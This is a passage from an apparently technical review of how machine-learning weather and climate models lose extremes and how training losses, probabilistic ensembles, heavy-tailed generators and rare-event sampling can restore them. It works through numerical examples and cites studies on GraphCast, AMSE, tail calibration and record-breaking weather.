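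In the worked example, every day on which the model predicted 2.4 gets the same inflated forecast of 3. The outcomes on those days average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. About one in six exceeds 3, and about one in six is below 1.8. No function of the prediction alone can separate the dangerous days from the harmless ones.

A model's average bias is a poor guide to how much a correction could improve its forecasts. ECMWF's AIFS, for example, underestimated peak winds in the cyclones of 2025 by 28.8 knots on average, with a mean absolute error of 28.9 knots. Adding 28.8 knots to every forecast would remove the bias, and if every forecast had been too low by exactly that amount, it would also remove all the error. But the published figures also fit a case in which half the forecasts were right and half were 57.6 knots too low. The correction would then leave the average error at 28.8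 knots and make the forecast winds far too strong for half the storms.

Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones clearly beat GenCast on intensity even after they had corrected the bias in GenCast's winds. This suggests that correcting a bias leaves considerable room for improvement, though other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

A correction can do better if it uses variables other than the one it corrects. The machine-learning forecasts of Storm Ciarán, for example, predicted the central pressure almost exactly but made the winds far too weak. A map from forecast wind to observed wind would give Ciarán the same correction as any other storm with the same forecast wind. A regression that also used the forecast pressure, and perhaps the storm's size and speed, could account for Ciarán's unusual depth. Even fitting separate quantile maps for deep and shallow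 storms would use some of this information, provided that each group contains enough storms to fit the tail of its distribution.

The benefit depends on how much of the remaining uncertainty the added information removes. If it explained half of the leftover variance of 0.36 in the worked example, the squared error would fall to 0.18, the correlation would rise from 0.8 to about 0.91, and the average prediction for an outcome of 3 would rise from 1.92 to 2.46 without stretching. Predictions above 3 would still be only about a third as common as outcomes above 3.

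## Changing the training loss

Correcting a trained model's outputs cannot separate two cases for which the model made the same prediction. Suppose one harbour is certain to get a wind of 13 metres per second, while another has a 10 percent chance of 40 and will otherwise get 10. Both have a mean of 13, so a model trained on squared error predicts 13 for both, even if its inputs show which harbour is at risk. Training the same network with a different loss can make the two predictions differ. But it also changes which quantity the model predicts, and some losses produce more extremes only by making the model predict something most users would not ask for.

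### Counting errors on extremes more heavily

The simplest change is to multiply the error by a weight w whenever an extreme occurs. For the harbour at risk, with p as the probability of a storm, the expected loss of a forecast x is

wp(40 − x)² + (1 − p)(x − 10)²,

which is smallest at

x = [40wp + 10(1 − p)] / [wp + (1 − p)].

With a weight of w, the forecast is the average outcome in an imaginary climate where the odds of a storm are w times higher. With p = 0.1, a weight of 1 gives a forecast of 13 and a weight of 9 gives 25. The harbour where the wind is certain to be 13 still gets a forecast of 13, so the weighted loss gives the two harbours different forecasts.

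Weighting storms more heavily causes more false alarms. If ten harbours each run this risk and a service issues a warning whenever the forecast exceeds 20, then without weighting it issues no warnings and misses the one storm that occurs on average. With a weight of 9, it issues ten warnings, nine of them false, and the expected unweighted squared error rises from 81 to 225. In effect, the service now warns when the chance of a storm exceeds one in 19, rather than one in three. Including every storm nine times in the training data would have the same effect.

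A related idea is to penalise underestimates more than overestimates. When only two outcomes are possible, this has nearly the same effect, because a forecast between 10 and 40 is too low exactly when the storm arrives. The table shows the best forecast under several such losses, including two from 2024.

| Training loss | Best forecast, 10% chance of a storm | Best forecast, 20% chance of a storm |
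|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Squared error, storms weighted 1.23 times | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Squared error, storms weighted 1.52 times | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Squared error, storms weighted 9 times | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Absolute error | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Absolute error, with low forecasts raised to the power 1.5 | 10.0 | 32.9 |
| Absolute error, with low forecasts raised to the power 2 | 35.5 | 38.0 |

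The loss with the exponent of 1.5 comes from Narula, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing skill of historical rainfall data based monsoon rainfall prediction in India*. They trained networks to predict rain across India from the previous 3 to 20 days of rainfall. Under their loss, a forecast 25 millimetres too high has a loss of 25, and one 25 millimetres too low has a loss of 125. They chose 1.5 by trial, because higher exponents made the peaks much too high and lower ones left them too low. The choice is delicate because, as the table shows, the best forecast with an exponent of 1.5 jumps from no storm to nearly a full storm as the chance of a storm rises from 10 to 20 percent. The best forecast also depends on the units. At a 10 percent chance, it is 10 metres per second if the winds are in metres per second, but 108 kilometres per hour, or 30 metres per second, if the same winds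 are in kilometres per hour.

Narula and colleagues emphasise how much heavy rain their networks caught. When more than 60 millimetres fell in three days, the networks had forecast more than 20 millimetres in 95 percent of cases. But the networks also forecast heavy rain too often. In 20 large cities, they forecast at least 60 millimetres 1,385 times, but that much fell only 512 times. For one-day forecasts of at least 30 millimetres, the counts were 504 and 332. One would expect the loss to cause this exaggeration, but Narula and colleagues did not train a network on squared error for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of it the loss caused.

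Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a milder loss, Exloss, for global weather forecasts in *ExtremeCast*. Exloss gives extra weight to an error when the outcome is in the top or bottom tenth of values and the forecast is not extreme enough. They derive a factor of 10/9 for the error, which becomes 100/81, or about 1.23, after squaring. Their final formula squares the result again, which would make the weight about 1.52. With either weight, the effect appears modest in the table. They justify the weight by arguing that squared error fails on extremes because the distribution of maximum values is lopsided. That can't be the whole explanation, since the worked example loses its extremes even though its distribution is symmetrical.

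In five-day forecasts, Exloss alone reduced the shortfall in the high quantiles of east–west surface wind from 12.0 to 7.9 percent. ExtremeCast also has a diffusion model that adds detail and a step that widens the range of values in each map. With both of these but without Exloss, the shortfall was 3.0 percent, and with all three it was 1.2 percent. The overall squared error remained comparable to that of other leading models.

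Xu and colleagues also report better detection of extremes at individual locations, but the score they use can rise just because forecasts are exaggerated. This score, the symmetric extremal dependency index (SEDI), combines the share of extremes that the model caught with the share of ordinary cases that it wrongly called extreme. Ordinary cases are so numerous that even many false alarms make up only a small share of them. In the worked example with r = 0.8 and a threshold of 3, SEDI is 0.53 for the conditional mean, 0.70 for the version with natural spread and 0.86 for the version stretched further, even though all three contain the same information. Exloss alone raised SEDI from 0.43 to 0.52 for the strongest winds, but this doesn't show that the model got better at distinguishing dangerous days from harmless ones.

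In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) applied a weighting scheme that Hess and Boers had proposed for rainfall to the CRPS of probabilistic wind forecasts at 124 British weather stations. The scheme gave more weight to stronger observed winds. On cases in the top tenth of winds, the model trained this way had a 26 percent better CRPS than one trained on the ordinary CRPS. But over all cases, its forecast probabilities of winds that strong had an 18 percent worse Brier score, because it predicted extremes far too often.

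### Scoring strength and placement separately

Subich and colleagues' AMSE, short for adjusted mean squared error, deals with smoothing more directly. With a and b as the amplitudes of the forecast and the real weather at one scale, and c as their coherence, the squared error at that scale is

a² + b² − 2abc = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

The first term on the right is the error in strength, and the second is the error in placement. Because a also appears in the placement term, a model can reduce its penalty for misplaced detail by weakening all the detail. At the correct strength, a = b, the first term is flat but the second still falls as a shrinks, so some smoothing lowers the loss unless the coherence is perfect.

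AMSE replaces the product ab with the larger of a² and b²:

AMSE = Σₖ [(aₖ − bₖ)² + 2 max(aₖ², bₖ²)(1 − cₖ)].

When the forecast is too weak, the placement term is now 2b²(1 − c), which doesn't depend on a. Only the strength term does, and it is smallest at a = b. When the forecast is too strong, both terms grow with a. The loss is therefore smallest when the forecast amplitude equals the real one, however poor the coherence is.

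With a coherence of 0.5, for example, squared error is lowest when the predicted waves are at half strength, but AMSE is 1.25b² at half strength and b² at full strength. With a coherence of zero, AMSE is 3b² for a nearly blank map and 2b² for a realistic but wholly misplaced one. The model can lower the placement term only by predicting the pattern better.

AMSE has to compare variability at each scale separately. If it compared only the map's total variability, a model could make up for missing small-scale detail by exaggerating the large-scale weather. AMSE has no parameter to tune, unlike the mixture of losses in NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network and also preserves fine detail.

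The new target resembles the s = 1 row of the worked example, so AMSE is close to variance inflation, applied scale by scale during training. When Subich and colleagues filtered out the large-scale weather from forecasts of Storm Eunice in February 2022, the models trained with squared error and with AMSE placed very similar small-scale structures, but those from AMSE were stronger. Unlike a fixed inflation factor, the network can adjust the strength to the day's weather, and it learns to start each forecast step from a sharp map. The published comparisons do not include plain inflation of each scale, so how much this adds is unknown.

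### What AMSE did for GraphCast

Subich and colleagues took the quarter-degree version of GraphCast and continued its training with AMSE on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. They began with single six-hour steps and gradually lengthened the forecasts to 12 steps, or three days. This took about 26 days of computation on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They tested the resulting model on data from 2022.

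The main result is an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. The improvement is real, but the ratio of these figures doesn't measure its size, because they mark opposite faults. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their natural energy (the square of the amplitude) at wavelengths of 1,250 kilometres, and more at shorter ones. The retrained model never lost detail in this way, though it was slightly too smooth at intermediate scales. Its figure of 160 kilometres is about the wavelength below which its forecasts had too much energy at long lead times.

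The longer chain helped control this surplus. A version trained only on single six-hour steps produced too much energy at wavelengths below about 450 kilometres, and its longer forecasts were less accurate at every scale. A loss that preserves amplitude over a single step can therefore still let errors build up during a longer forecast.

For tropical cyclones, Subich and colleagues compared forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022 with observed storms. The original GraphCast made cyclones too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in the ECMWF analysis, with no change in the accuracy of their positions. But the analysis itself made the storms too weak, and AMSE removed the smoothing without correcting this error in the training targets. The analysis also underestimated strong surface winds over North America, where the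 98th percentile of winter wind was about 11.5 metres per second at weather stations and about 10 in the analysis. The retrained model's winds followed the analysis, while the original's were weaker still. Temperature extremes were realistic in both models, probably because surface temperature depends strongly on elevation, which the models receive as an input.

Subich and colleagues repeated the procedure with squared error and with absolute error to check that extra training alone hadn't sharpened the forecasts. Both versions remained too smooth, though absolute error preserved somewhat more detail at intermediate scales. The starting model, data and schedule were the same, so the difference in sharpness comes from the loss.

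In the same comparison, AMSE clearly made the maps more realistic but did not clearly make ensemble forecasts more informative. The researchers combined forecasts started at different times into small ensembles and calculated the CRPS. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, five days ahead, it was 0.691 for the original model, 0.664 after more training on squared error, 0.654 with absolute error and 0.653 with AMSE. Most of the improvement over the original therefore came from the extra training. Over the 12 combinations of variable and lead time reported, absolute error scored best in eight and AMSE in four.

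AMSE also suits some variables better than others. For rain, the CRPS got worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. The split into strength and placement makes sense for waves that fluctuate independently and roughly normally, but rain's waves do not, because rain is patchy and never negative. Even for wind, matching the amplitude at every scale determines only the variance. A sharp gust forms where many waves peak together, so a map with the right amplitudes but unrelated waves would have too few sharp gusts. One should therefore check the tail separately after training with AMSE.

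### Weighting the tail of a predictive distribution

If the model predicts a full distribution, a loss can emphasise extremes without encouraging exaggeration. The trick is to put the weight on levels of wind instead of on cases. In the paper that defines tail calibration at a threshold, Wessel and colleagues add γ times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the ordinary CRPS, which gives

∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² (1 + γ1{z ≥ t}) dz.

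Errors in the forecast probability of exceeding a level z count 1 + γ times as much when z is at or above the threshold t, on calm days as well as windy ones. The combined score is still strictly proper. The sum needs the ordinary CRPS because the threshold-weighted part alone does not depend on how the forecast spreads its probability below t.

Their other method penalises poor tail calibration directly. It combines the occurrence and severity checks in one number. With O as the occurrence ratio and vᵢ as the severity values F_t(y) of the n outcomes above t, in increasing order, the penalty is

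(1/n) Σᵢ |O·vᵢ − i/n|.

The penalty is close to zero when extremes are as frequent and as severe as forecast. If the forecasts get the severity right but give extremes only half their true probability, O is 2 and the penalty is about 0.5. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in severity, the severity values became more even but the forecasts got much worse on every other measure. Nothing in that version stopped the model from giving extremes the wrong probability, so it brought the forecaster's dilemma into training.

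They tested both methods on forecasts of wind three days ahead at the same 124 British stations. The models took the average and spread of the Met Office's physics-based ensemble, along with the time of year, and produced a corrected distribution. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5 percent of observations exceeded. There were three classes of model, in order of flexibility:

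- ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which assumes a normal distribution cut off at zero and calculates its centre and width from simple linear formulas,
- a distributional regression network, which assumes the same distribution but uses a neural network to calculate its centre and width,
- a conditional generative model, a neural network that turns random noise into possible wind speeds and assumes no particular distribution.

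More flexibility did not by itself produce a calibrated tail. The simple model trained on the ordinary CRPS was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. Wessel and colleagues trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starts. The regression networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some had reasonable tails and others very poor ones. All 100 generative models were miscalibrated for extremes, even though they could produce a tail of another shape. Someone who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore leaves the quality of its tail largely to chance.

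The next table shows how much each addition improved the forecasts on later data, with γ = 5. The figures are percentage improvements over training on the CRPS alone, so negative ones mean the forecasts got worse. For the networks, they compare averages over the 100 runs.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
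| EMOS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.1 | −14 | 45 |
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −1.2 | −187 | 65 |
| Regression network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 49 |
| Regression network | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −0.7 | −16 | 2 |
| Generative model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 49 |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −2.0 | −42 | 57 |

The weighted score looks like the better first choice. It removed nearly half the tail calibration error in every class and worsened the CRPS by no more than 0.2 percent. The tail penalty removed more of the error in two classes, but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. For EMOS, it increased the overall calibration error by 187 percent. That error was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms, but the CRPS was nearly 5 percent worse. The penalty also worsened the threshold-weighted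 CRPS in all three classes, so although the probabilities of extremes became more reliable on average in two of them, they became less useful for telling one day from another.

The average gain for the regression networks was small, but it varied widely. The penalty helped the networks with the worst tails and slightly harmed some that were already good. Both additions greatly reduced the differences between runs, which may matter as much as the average improvement to someone who can train only one model.

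The values of γ are not comparable between the two methods because the scores have different scales, so a smaller penalty might offer a better compromise. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare disasters, because an average station exceeds the threshold in roughly nine days' worth of observations a year, and Wessel and colleagues did not have enough data to study much higher thresholds.

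### Estimating the true inputs

The losses so far change how training scores the outputs. Ting's LatentNN, a remedy for attenuation, instead changes how training treats the inputs, by estimating the true ones together with the network's weights. With xᵢ as the measured input, x̂ᵢ as the estimated true one and f as the network, the loss is

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(x̂ᵢ))²/σ_y² + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²/σ_x².

Here σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the measurement errors in inputs and outputs. The first sum penalizes errors in fitting the outcomes, and the second penalizes differences between the estimated and measured inputs. The method starts with x̂ᵢ = xᵢ and adjusts these estimates and the weights together by gradient descent.

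Deming regression is the straight-line case of this adjustment. If y = βx, the best estimate of a true input is a weighted average of the reading x and the value y/β that the outcome implies. The weight on the reading is σ_y²/(σ_y² + β²σ_x²). If β = 2 and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the reading gets a weight of 0.2 and the value implied by the outcome gets 0.8. For a reading of 3 and an outcome of 4, the estimated input is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Making this adjustment for every example undoes the horizontal scatter that made the fitted line too shallow.

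Ting tested LatentNN on artificial data with 1,000 training examples and measured the slope of predictions against true outcomes, where 1 means no compression. With one input and as much noise as signal, the slope was about 0.5 for an ordinary network and about 1 for LatentNN, though LatentNN's results varied more from run to run as the noise grew. With three correlated inputs at the same noise level, the slopes were about 0.2 and 0.7. With ten or more inputs, LatentNN's slope was about 0.9 at that noise level and about 1 once the signal was at least twice the noise. Three inputs are harder than one because there are more unknowns to estimate, and harder than ten because there are too few redundant readings to help. Ting's rule of thumb is that the correction works best when the measurement error is less than about half the natural range of the data.

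These results may make LatentNN look somewhat better than it is, because Ting tuned the strength of its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to maximise this same slope on validation data, but tuned the ordinary network's to minimise prediction error. LatentNN needs reliable values for σ_x and σ_y, and it adds an unknown for every input of every training example, so a thousand examples with 30 inputs each add 30,000 unknowns. Without regularisation, the network can adjust its estimated inputs to fit the training data instead of learning a relationship that holds for new data.

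LatentNN has a more basic limit with new cases. Their outcomes are unknown, so it can't estimate the true input and has to apply the recovered relationship to the noisy reading. In the worked example with r = 0.8, this gives the most stretched predictions, which have a standard deviation of 1.25. Their slope is perfect, but they include extremes far too often. So when new inputs are as noisy as the training inputs, predictions that exaggerate extremes score better on Ting's measure of success.

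LatentNN is useful for recovering the underlying relationship, and also when the model will receive much cleaner inputs than it trained on. For example, an astronomer might have to train a model on noisy spectra from an old survey and then apply it to nearly noiseless spectra from a new one.

### Which loss suits which cause

If extremes are missing because training averaged out unpredictable detail, the choice of loss depends on what the user needs. AMSE suits users who need a single realistic map, for instance as input to another model, and can accept some misplaced detail. It needs a variable whose variation separates sensibly by scale, so it is a reasonable choice for wind but a poor one for rain. Someone deciding whether to close a port needs probabilities, so a predictive distribution trained on the CRPS, with extra weight above the threshold that matters, is more suitable. The tail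 penalty is worth trying if the tail is still miscalibrated and the user can accept worse forecasts of ordinary weather.

Asymmetric losses are defensible when a service must issue one number and knows how much worse a low forecast is than a high one. The service should base the weight on that difference and tell users that the number is no longer the expected outcome. Raising an exponent until the peaks look right does not control the false alarm rate.

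LatentNN is suited to cases where the training inputs are noisier than the inputs the model will receive in use and no clean training set exists. When the noise is the same in training and in use, there is no reason to replace ordinary squared error.

No loss in this section can make up for training data that lack strong events or understate them. GraphCast's cyclones, for example, were still weaker than observed ones after AMSE training.

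## Predicting a distribution and supplying extremes the data lack

In the worked example with r = 0.8, when the point prediction for a day is 2.4, the outcome has a 16 percent chance of exceeding 3. A port that closes whenever that chance is at least 10 percent would close, but only a predictive distribution gives the chance. The distribution can be predicted from the same inputs as the point prediction, because it only keeps the spread that averaging discards.

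Weather models usually represent the distribution as an ensemble of samples. On the day in the example, about eight of 50 samples would exceed 3. Training a network to produce such samples is difficult because the data contain only one outcome for each day.

### How training produces sharp samples

One way is to train on the CRPS. For M samples x₁ to x_M and an outcome y, an unbiased estimate of the score is

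CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σⱼ≠ₗ |xⱼ − xₗ|.

The first sum is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. On its own, it would pull every sample to the median. The second sum is the average distance between samples. It is subtracted, so samples that differ from each other lower the score.

Suppose the harbour has a 10 percent chance of a 40 metre-per-second wind and otherwise gets 10, and the model draws two samples. If both samples are always 13, which is the mean, the expected score is 5.4. If both are always 10, it is 3. If each sample is independently 40 a tenth of the time and 10 otherwise, the average distance to the outcome is 5.4, but the score subtracts half the average distance between the samples, which leaves 2.7. The network therefore gets its best, lowest score by putting a full-strength storm into a tenth of its samples.

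This score is calculated for one place and one variable at a time, so it doesn't directly test whether a sample is realistic as a whole. FGN was trained on such a score, and Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether its cyclones pair strong winds with low pressures as real ones do. After they removed the differences in the separate distributions of wind and pressure, FGN reproduced the relationship between the two in ECMWF's analysis.

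Diffusion models reach sharp samples by a less obvious route, since they train on squared error. As Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, explain, one adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to a real map x and trains a network to predict x from the noisy version x̃. The best prediction is a conditional mean,

E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ²∇log p_σ(x̃),

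where p_σ is the density of the noisy data. The last term points towards maps that are more probable. To draw a sample, one starts from pure noise and moves in that direction in small steps while lowering σ.

Suppose the noisy value at the harbour is 35. With σ = 100, the value carries almost no information and the network predicts 13.1, close to the overall mean. With σ = 10 it predicts 30.7, and with σ = 5 it predicts 40.0. Every step uses an average, but by the last steps only one outcome is still compatible with the noisy value, so the average is that outcome.

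Individual samples are sharp, but averaging them removes that sharpness. In the worked example, averaging 50 samples cuts the probability of exceeding 3 from 0.00135 to about 0.0001 and the expected squared error from 0.72 to 0.37, which nearly restores the original point prediction. Calculating a storm's damage for each sample and then averaging the results therefore gives a better estimate of expected damage than calculating it from the averaged prediction.

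### Probabilistic models on the records of 2022

These models do well in ordinary weather. In tests on 2023 data, FGN had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.3 percent of forecast targets, by 10.8 percent on average, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage extends to extremes by comparing four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. ArchesWeatherGen uses flow matching, GenCast-mini uses diffusion, and U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were trained on the CRPS. The study defined records as Zhang and colleagues had, but relative to ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. To test rarer events, it then moved each record threshold further out, in units of the local year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly extreme. The main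 score was the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases, so it penalized false alarms.

Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34 percent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat and 34 to 41 percent better on record cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage fell to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three of the models were 16 to 19 percent better, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small version of GenCast, was 29 percent worse. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast beat ECMWF's ensemble on wind records even though their CRPS over all wind cases was almost 20 percent worse.

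For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record, the two-day advantage grew to between 55 and 62 percent. This is weaker evidence that AI models can extrapolate than it seems, because only 28 cases over the whole year were that extreme, and neighbouring cells may share one heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without a record. The physics-based ensemble assigned heat this extreme a probability about eight times its observed frequency, so it was penalised heavily for false alarms. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is a different skill from predicting the heatwaves that happen. The results for extreme cold are more convincing evidence of that second skill. Two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average score on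 the cold that did occur was 0.38 kelvin, against 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble.

The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat at the record threshold, though they mostly did better again further out. They found the same sensitivity in the single-forecast models from the earlier record-breaking study. On the heat and cold records of 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the operational analysis. Wind was the only variable for which HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

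*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, a version of GenCast, on heat alone. All the forecasts were started from ECMWF's operational analysis and scored against it. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for record heat were 24 and 21 percent better than the raw physics-based ensemble's. EMOS, a standard statistical correction, improved the ensemble's score by 14 percent. Both AI models also passed the two tail calibration checks almost perfectly, with 0.94 to 0.97 records occurring for each one forecast. The raw ensemble underestimated the chance of records, with a ratio of 1.48, and the corrected ensemble overestimated it, with a ratio of 0.72.

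In the same study, between 39 and 45 percent of record temperatures were above every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI models and 9 to 16 percent for EMOS. EMOS looks as good as the AI models partly because it gives records too much probability. Even a correct forecast distribution can miss in this way. In the worked example, an outcome of 3 is above all 50 samples from the correct distribution about a third of the time, and still about a tenth of the time at r = 0.95.

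The two studies differ on the physics-based ensemble, which forecasts too few heat records in one and far too many very extreme ones in the other. They used different reference data and looked at different distances into the tail, and a small constant offset between ECMWF's model and ERA5 could create many false records far out in the tail. Station measurements are a better reference, and Wessel and colleagues report that these support their ranking.

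Tropical cyclones remain an exception, since FGN and GenCast still make their peak winds too weak. Predicting a distribution removes the reason to average, but it doesn't guarantee that the distribution's tail is right. Chalumeau and colleagues report that the physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10 percent of the analysis, although FGN located the strongest winds more accurately at nearly all lead times. In a separate comparison, GenCast's CRPS around cyclones was 3 to 5 percent lower than that of another AI ensemble, FourCastNet 3, but GenCast underestimated peak wind by more for the first six days.

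### Tails that Gaussian noise cannot reach

One reason the tail can be wrong is the input noise. Nearly all these generators turn normally distributed noise Z into an output g(Z). If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, the noise must be at least t/L from zero for the output to exceed g(0) by t. The probability of that falls roughly as exp(−t²/2L²), so the output's tail is no heavier than a Gaussian one, whatever the network has learned.

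Under one power law, an outcome exceeds y with probability y^(−3). It exceeds 10 with probability one in a thousand, 100 with one in a million and 1,000 with one in a billion. Normal noise exceeds 3.09, 4.75 and 6.00 with those probabilities. To turn this noise into the outcome, the generator must stretch it by an average factor of 54 between outcomes of 10 and 100, and by a factor of about 720 between 100 and 1,000. A network that kept the factor at 54 beyond 100 would produce 167 where the true value is 1,000.

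The limit matters when someone uses the generator to extrapolate a heavy-tailed quantity, such as rainfall or insured losses, beyond the range of the data. Within that range it need not matter, since a network can learn a large factor there. It also matters little for outcomes with light tails.

Diffusion models face the problem at the start of sampling. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) points out that heavy-tailed data stay heavy-tailed however much Gaussian noise one adds in a finite time, so a Gaussian starting point never quite matches the noised data. It proposes drawing the starting point from a separate heavy-tailed generator and using diffusion only for the fine detail. Other methods replace the Gaussian noise throughout. Denoising Lévy Probabilistic Models (DLPM) use α-stable noise, whose tail follows a power law with an index below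 2, and t-EDM uses noise from Student's t-distribution.

Matching the noise to the data seems the obvious thing to do, but it may not pay. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, derived upper limits on the error of DLPM and of a Gaussian diffusion model that adds noise without rescaling the data. With T as the length of the noising process, the error from an imperfect starting point shrinks as e^(−cT) for DLPM and only as T^(−1/2) for the Gaussian model. But DLPM's errors in learning to undo the noise add up over the steps, so its total behaves like

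e^(−cT) + Tε,

where ε is the error per step and falls slowly as the training set grows. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, for instance, the total is smallest at T = 4.6, where it is 0.056, and at T = 10 it has risen to 0.10. The Gaussian model's training error has no such factor of T.

This comparison explains how the advantage can disappear but does not show that it must. The limits rest on different assumptions about the data and hold only up to unknown constants. Cherkaoui and colleagues also attribute DLPM's fast start to how it shrinks the data while adding noise, which is unrelated to heavy tails.

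Their experiments also support this. On artificial heavy-tailed data with 150 dimensions and 25,000 training samples, the Gaussian models reproduced the tail better than the heavy-tailed ones at a probability of 1 in 10,000. t-EDM's tail hardly changed when they set its network to zero, as with the heavy-tailed generator they tested alongside Radial Tail Repair. On wildfire sizes, which have only one dimension, both heavy-tailed models clearly improved on their zeroed versions. This fits the explanation that heavy-tailed models need more data than high-dimensional problems usually offer. DLPM also did much better on rainfall in the eastern United States than on the artificial data, so the ranking doesn't hold for every dataset.

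They also tested rare categories, using an image set whose most common class had ten times as many examples as its rarest. A standard diffusion model recovered 56 percent of the rare classes' share, DLPM 11 percent and t-EDM 6 percent. This is weaker evidence about extremes, because an image from a rare class is not an extreme value. The networks were small, and each result comes from a single final training run. Still, someone with limited data has good reason to train a Gaussian model and correct its tail afterwards, as Cherkaoui and colleagues do with Radial Tail Repair.

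### Extreme quantiles in a climate emulator

Bouabid and colleagues provide a rare check of how far out a Gaussian diffusion model stays accurate. Their emulator imitates a conventional climate model. Given the rise in global mean temperature, it produces monthly maps of temperature, rain, humidity and wind in about one second each on a mid-range processor. They trained it on simulations with very low and very high emissions, then compared it with the climate model for 2080 to 2100 under an intermediate scenario left out of training.

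For most regions and seasons, the emulator's quantiles from 99 to 99.999 percent were within 10 percent of the climate model's. The errors tended to grow at the more extreme quantiles, where there are fewer examples to learn from. The emulator did worst on rain, making the 99 percent quantile too low in several regions and the most extreme quantiles much too high in many. Most of the errors were statistically significant, so they are small but systematic, and drawing more samples won't remove them.

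Monthly averages make the task easier, because a month's mean rainfall is far closer to normally distributed than the rain in its wettest hour. Bouabid and colleagues expect daily and hourly extremes to be harder. The intermediate scenario also lies between the two used in training, so the test requires interpolation.

Where the climate model's values vary little, such as in the Arctic in summer, the emulator's values vary too much, which is the opposite of the usual loss of variability. This may be because the network learns a smoothed version of ∇log p_σ, which spreads out narrow peaks in the distribution. Larger networks mostly fixed this problem, but not the errors in rainfall where dry and wet seasons alternate.

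### Extremes that are not in the data

A generator can only reproduce a distribution that its training data reveal. Good scores on record-breaking weather do not show whether it can go further, because a record in one grid cell may resemble weather that the model learned from another. When Sun and colleagues withheld all strong tropical cyclones from the training data, their model failed to forecast them. That model gives single forecasts, so repeating the test on a probabilistic model would be informative. If the data contain no example from anywhere, the missing information has to come from another source.

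Simulation is the most direct source of the missing extremes. A physics-based model generates them from equations of motion, heat and moisture, plus approximations for processes smaller than its grid, but it is slow. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimate that accurate sampling requires a simulation at least ten times as long as the event's return period. A once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave therefore requires at least 10,000 simulated years, which takes about 250 days to run at 40 simulated years a day.

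An error in the equations or approximations should show up where simulations and observations overlap. If the simulated 20-year heatwave is two degrees hotter than the observed one, there is little reason to trust the simulated 1,000-year heatwave. Agreement at 20 years is only partly reassuring, since a process such as soil drying may matter only in hotter weather. Beyond the observed range, the remaining warning sign is disagreement between models that approximate the small scales differently. Testing a network on simulations held out from its training cannot reveal such an error, because the same model produced the training and test simulations.

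### Steering simulations towards rare events

Rare-event sampling obtains more extremes from the same amount of simulation. It runs many simulations side by side, pauses them at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading for the event and stops some of the others. Each simulation carries a weight that keeps the probabilities right. For example, suppose 10 of 100 simulations seem to be heading for a heatwave, and each is replaced with ten slightly different copies, each with a weight of a tenth. If 30 of the 100 copies end in a heatwave, the estimated probability is 30 × 0.1/100, or 3 percent. Without copying, the original 100 simulations would be expected to produce only three heatwaves.

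The method depends on recognising early which simulations are likely to produce extremes. The usual rule picks those already hot, which fails when the current temperature is a poor predictor of the temperature two weeks later. Lancelin and colleagues instead trained an AI emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, and used its forecasts to decide which simulations to copy. They ran 400 simulations from 2 July and looked for extreme average temperatures over the week from 1 August, in France and the US Midwest. PlaSim is fast enough that they could check the results against 50,000 ordinary simulations.

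| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary simulations | Accurate up to return periods of about 50 years |
| 400 simulations, copying those already hot | Levels off beyond about 100 years, as if heatwaves had an upper limit |
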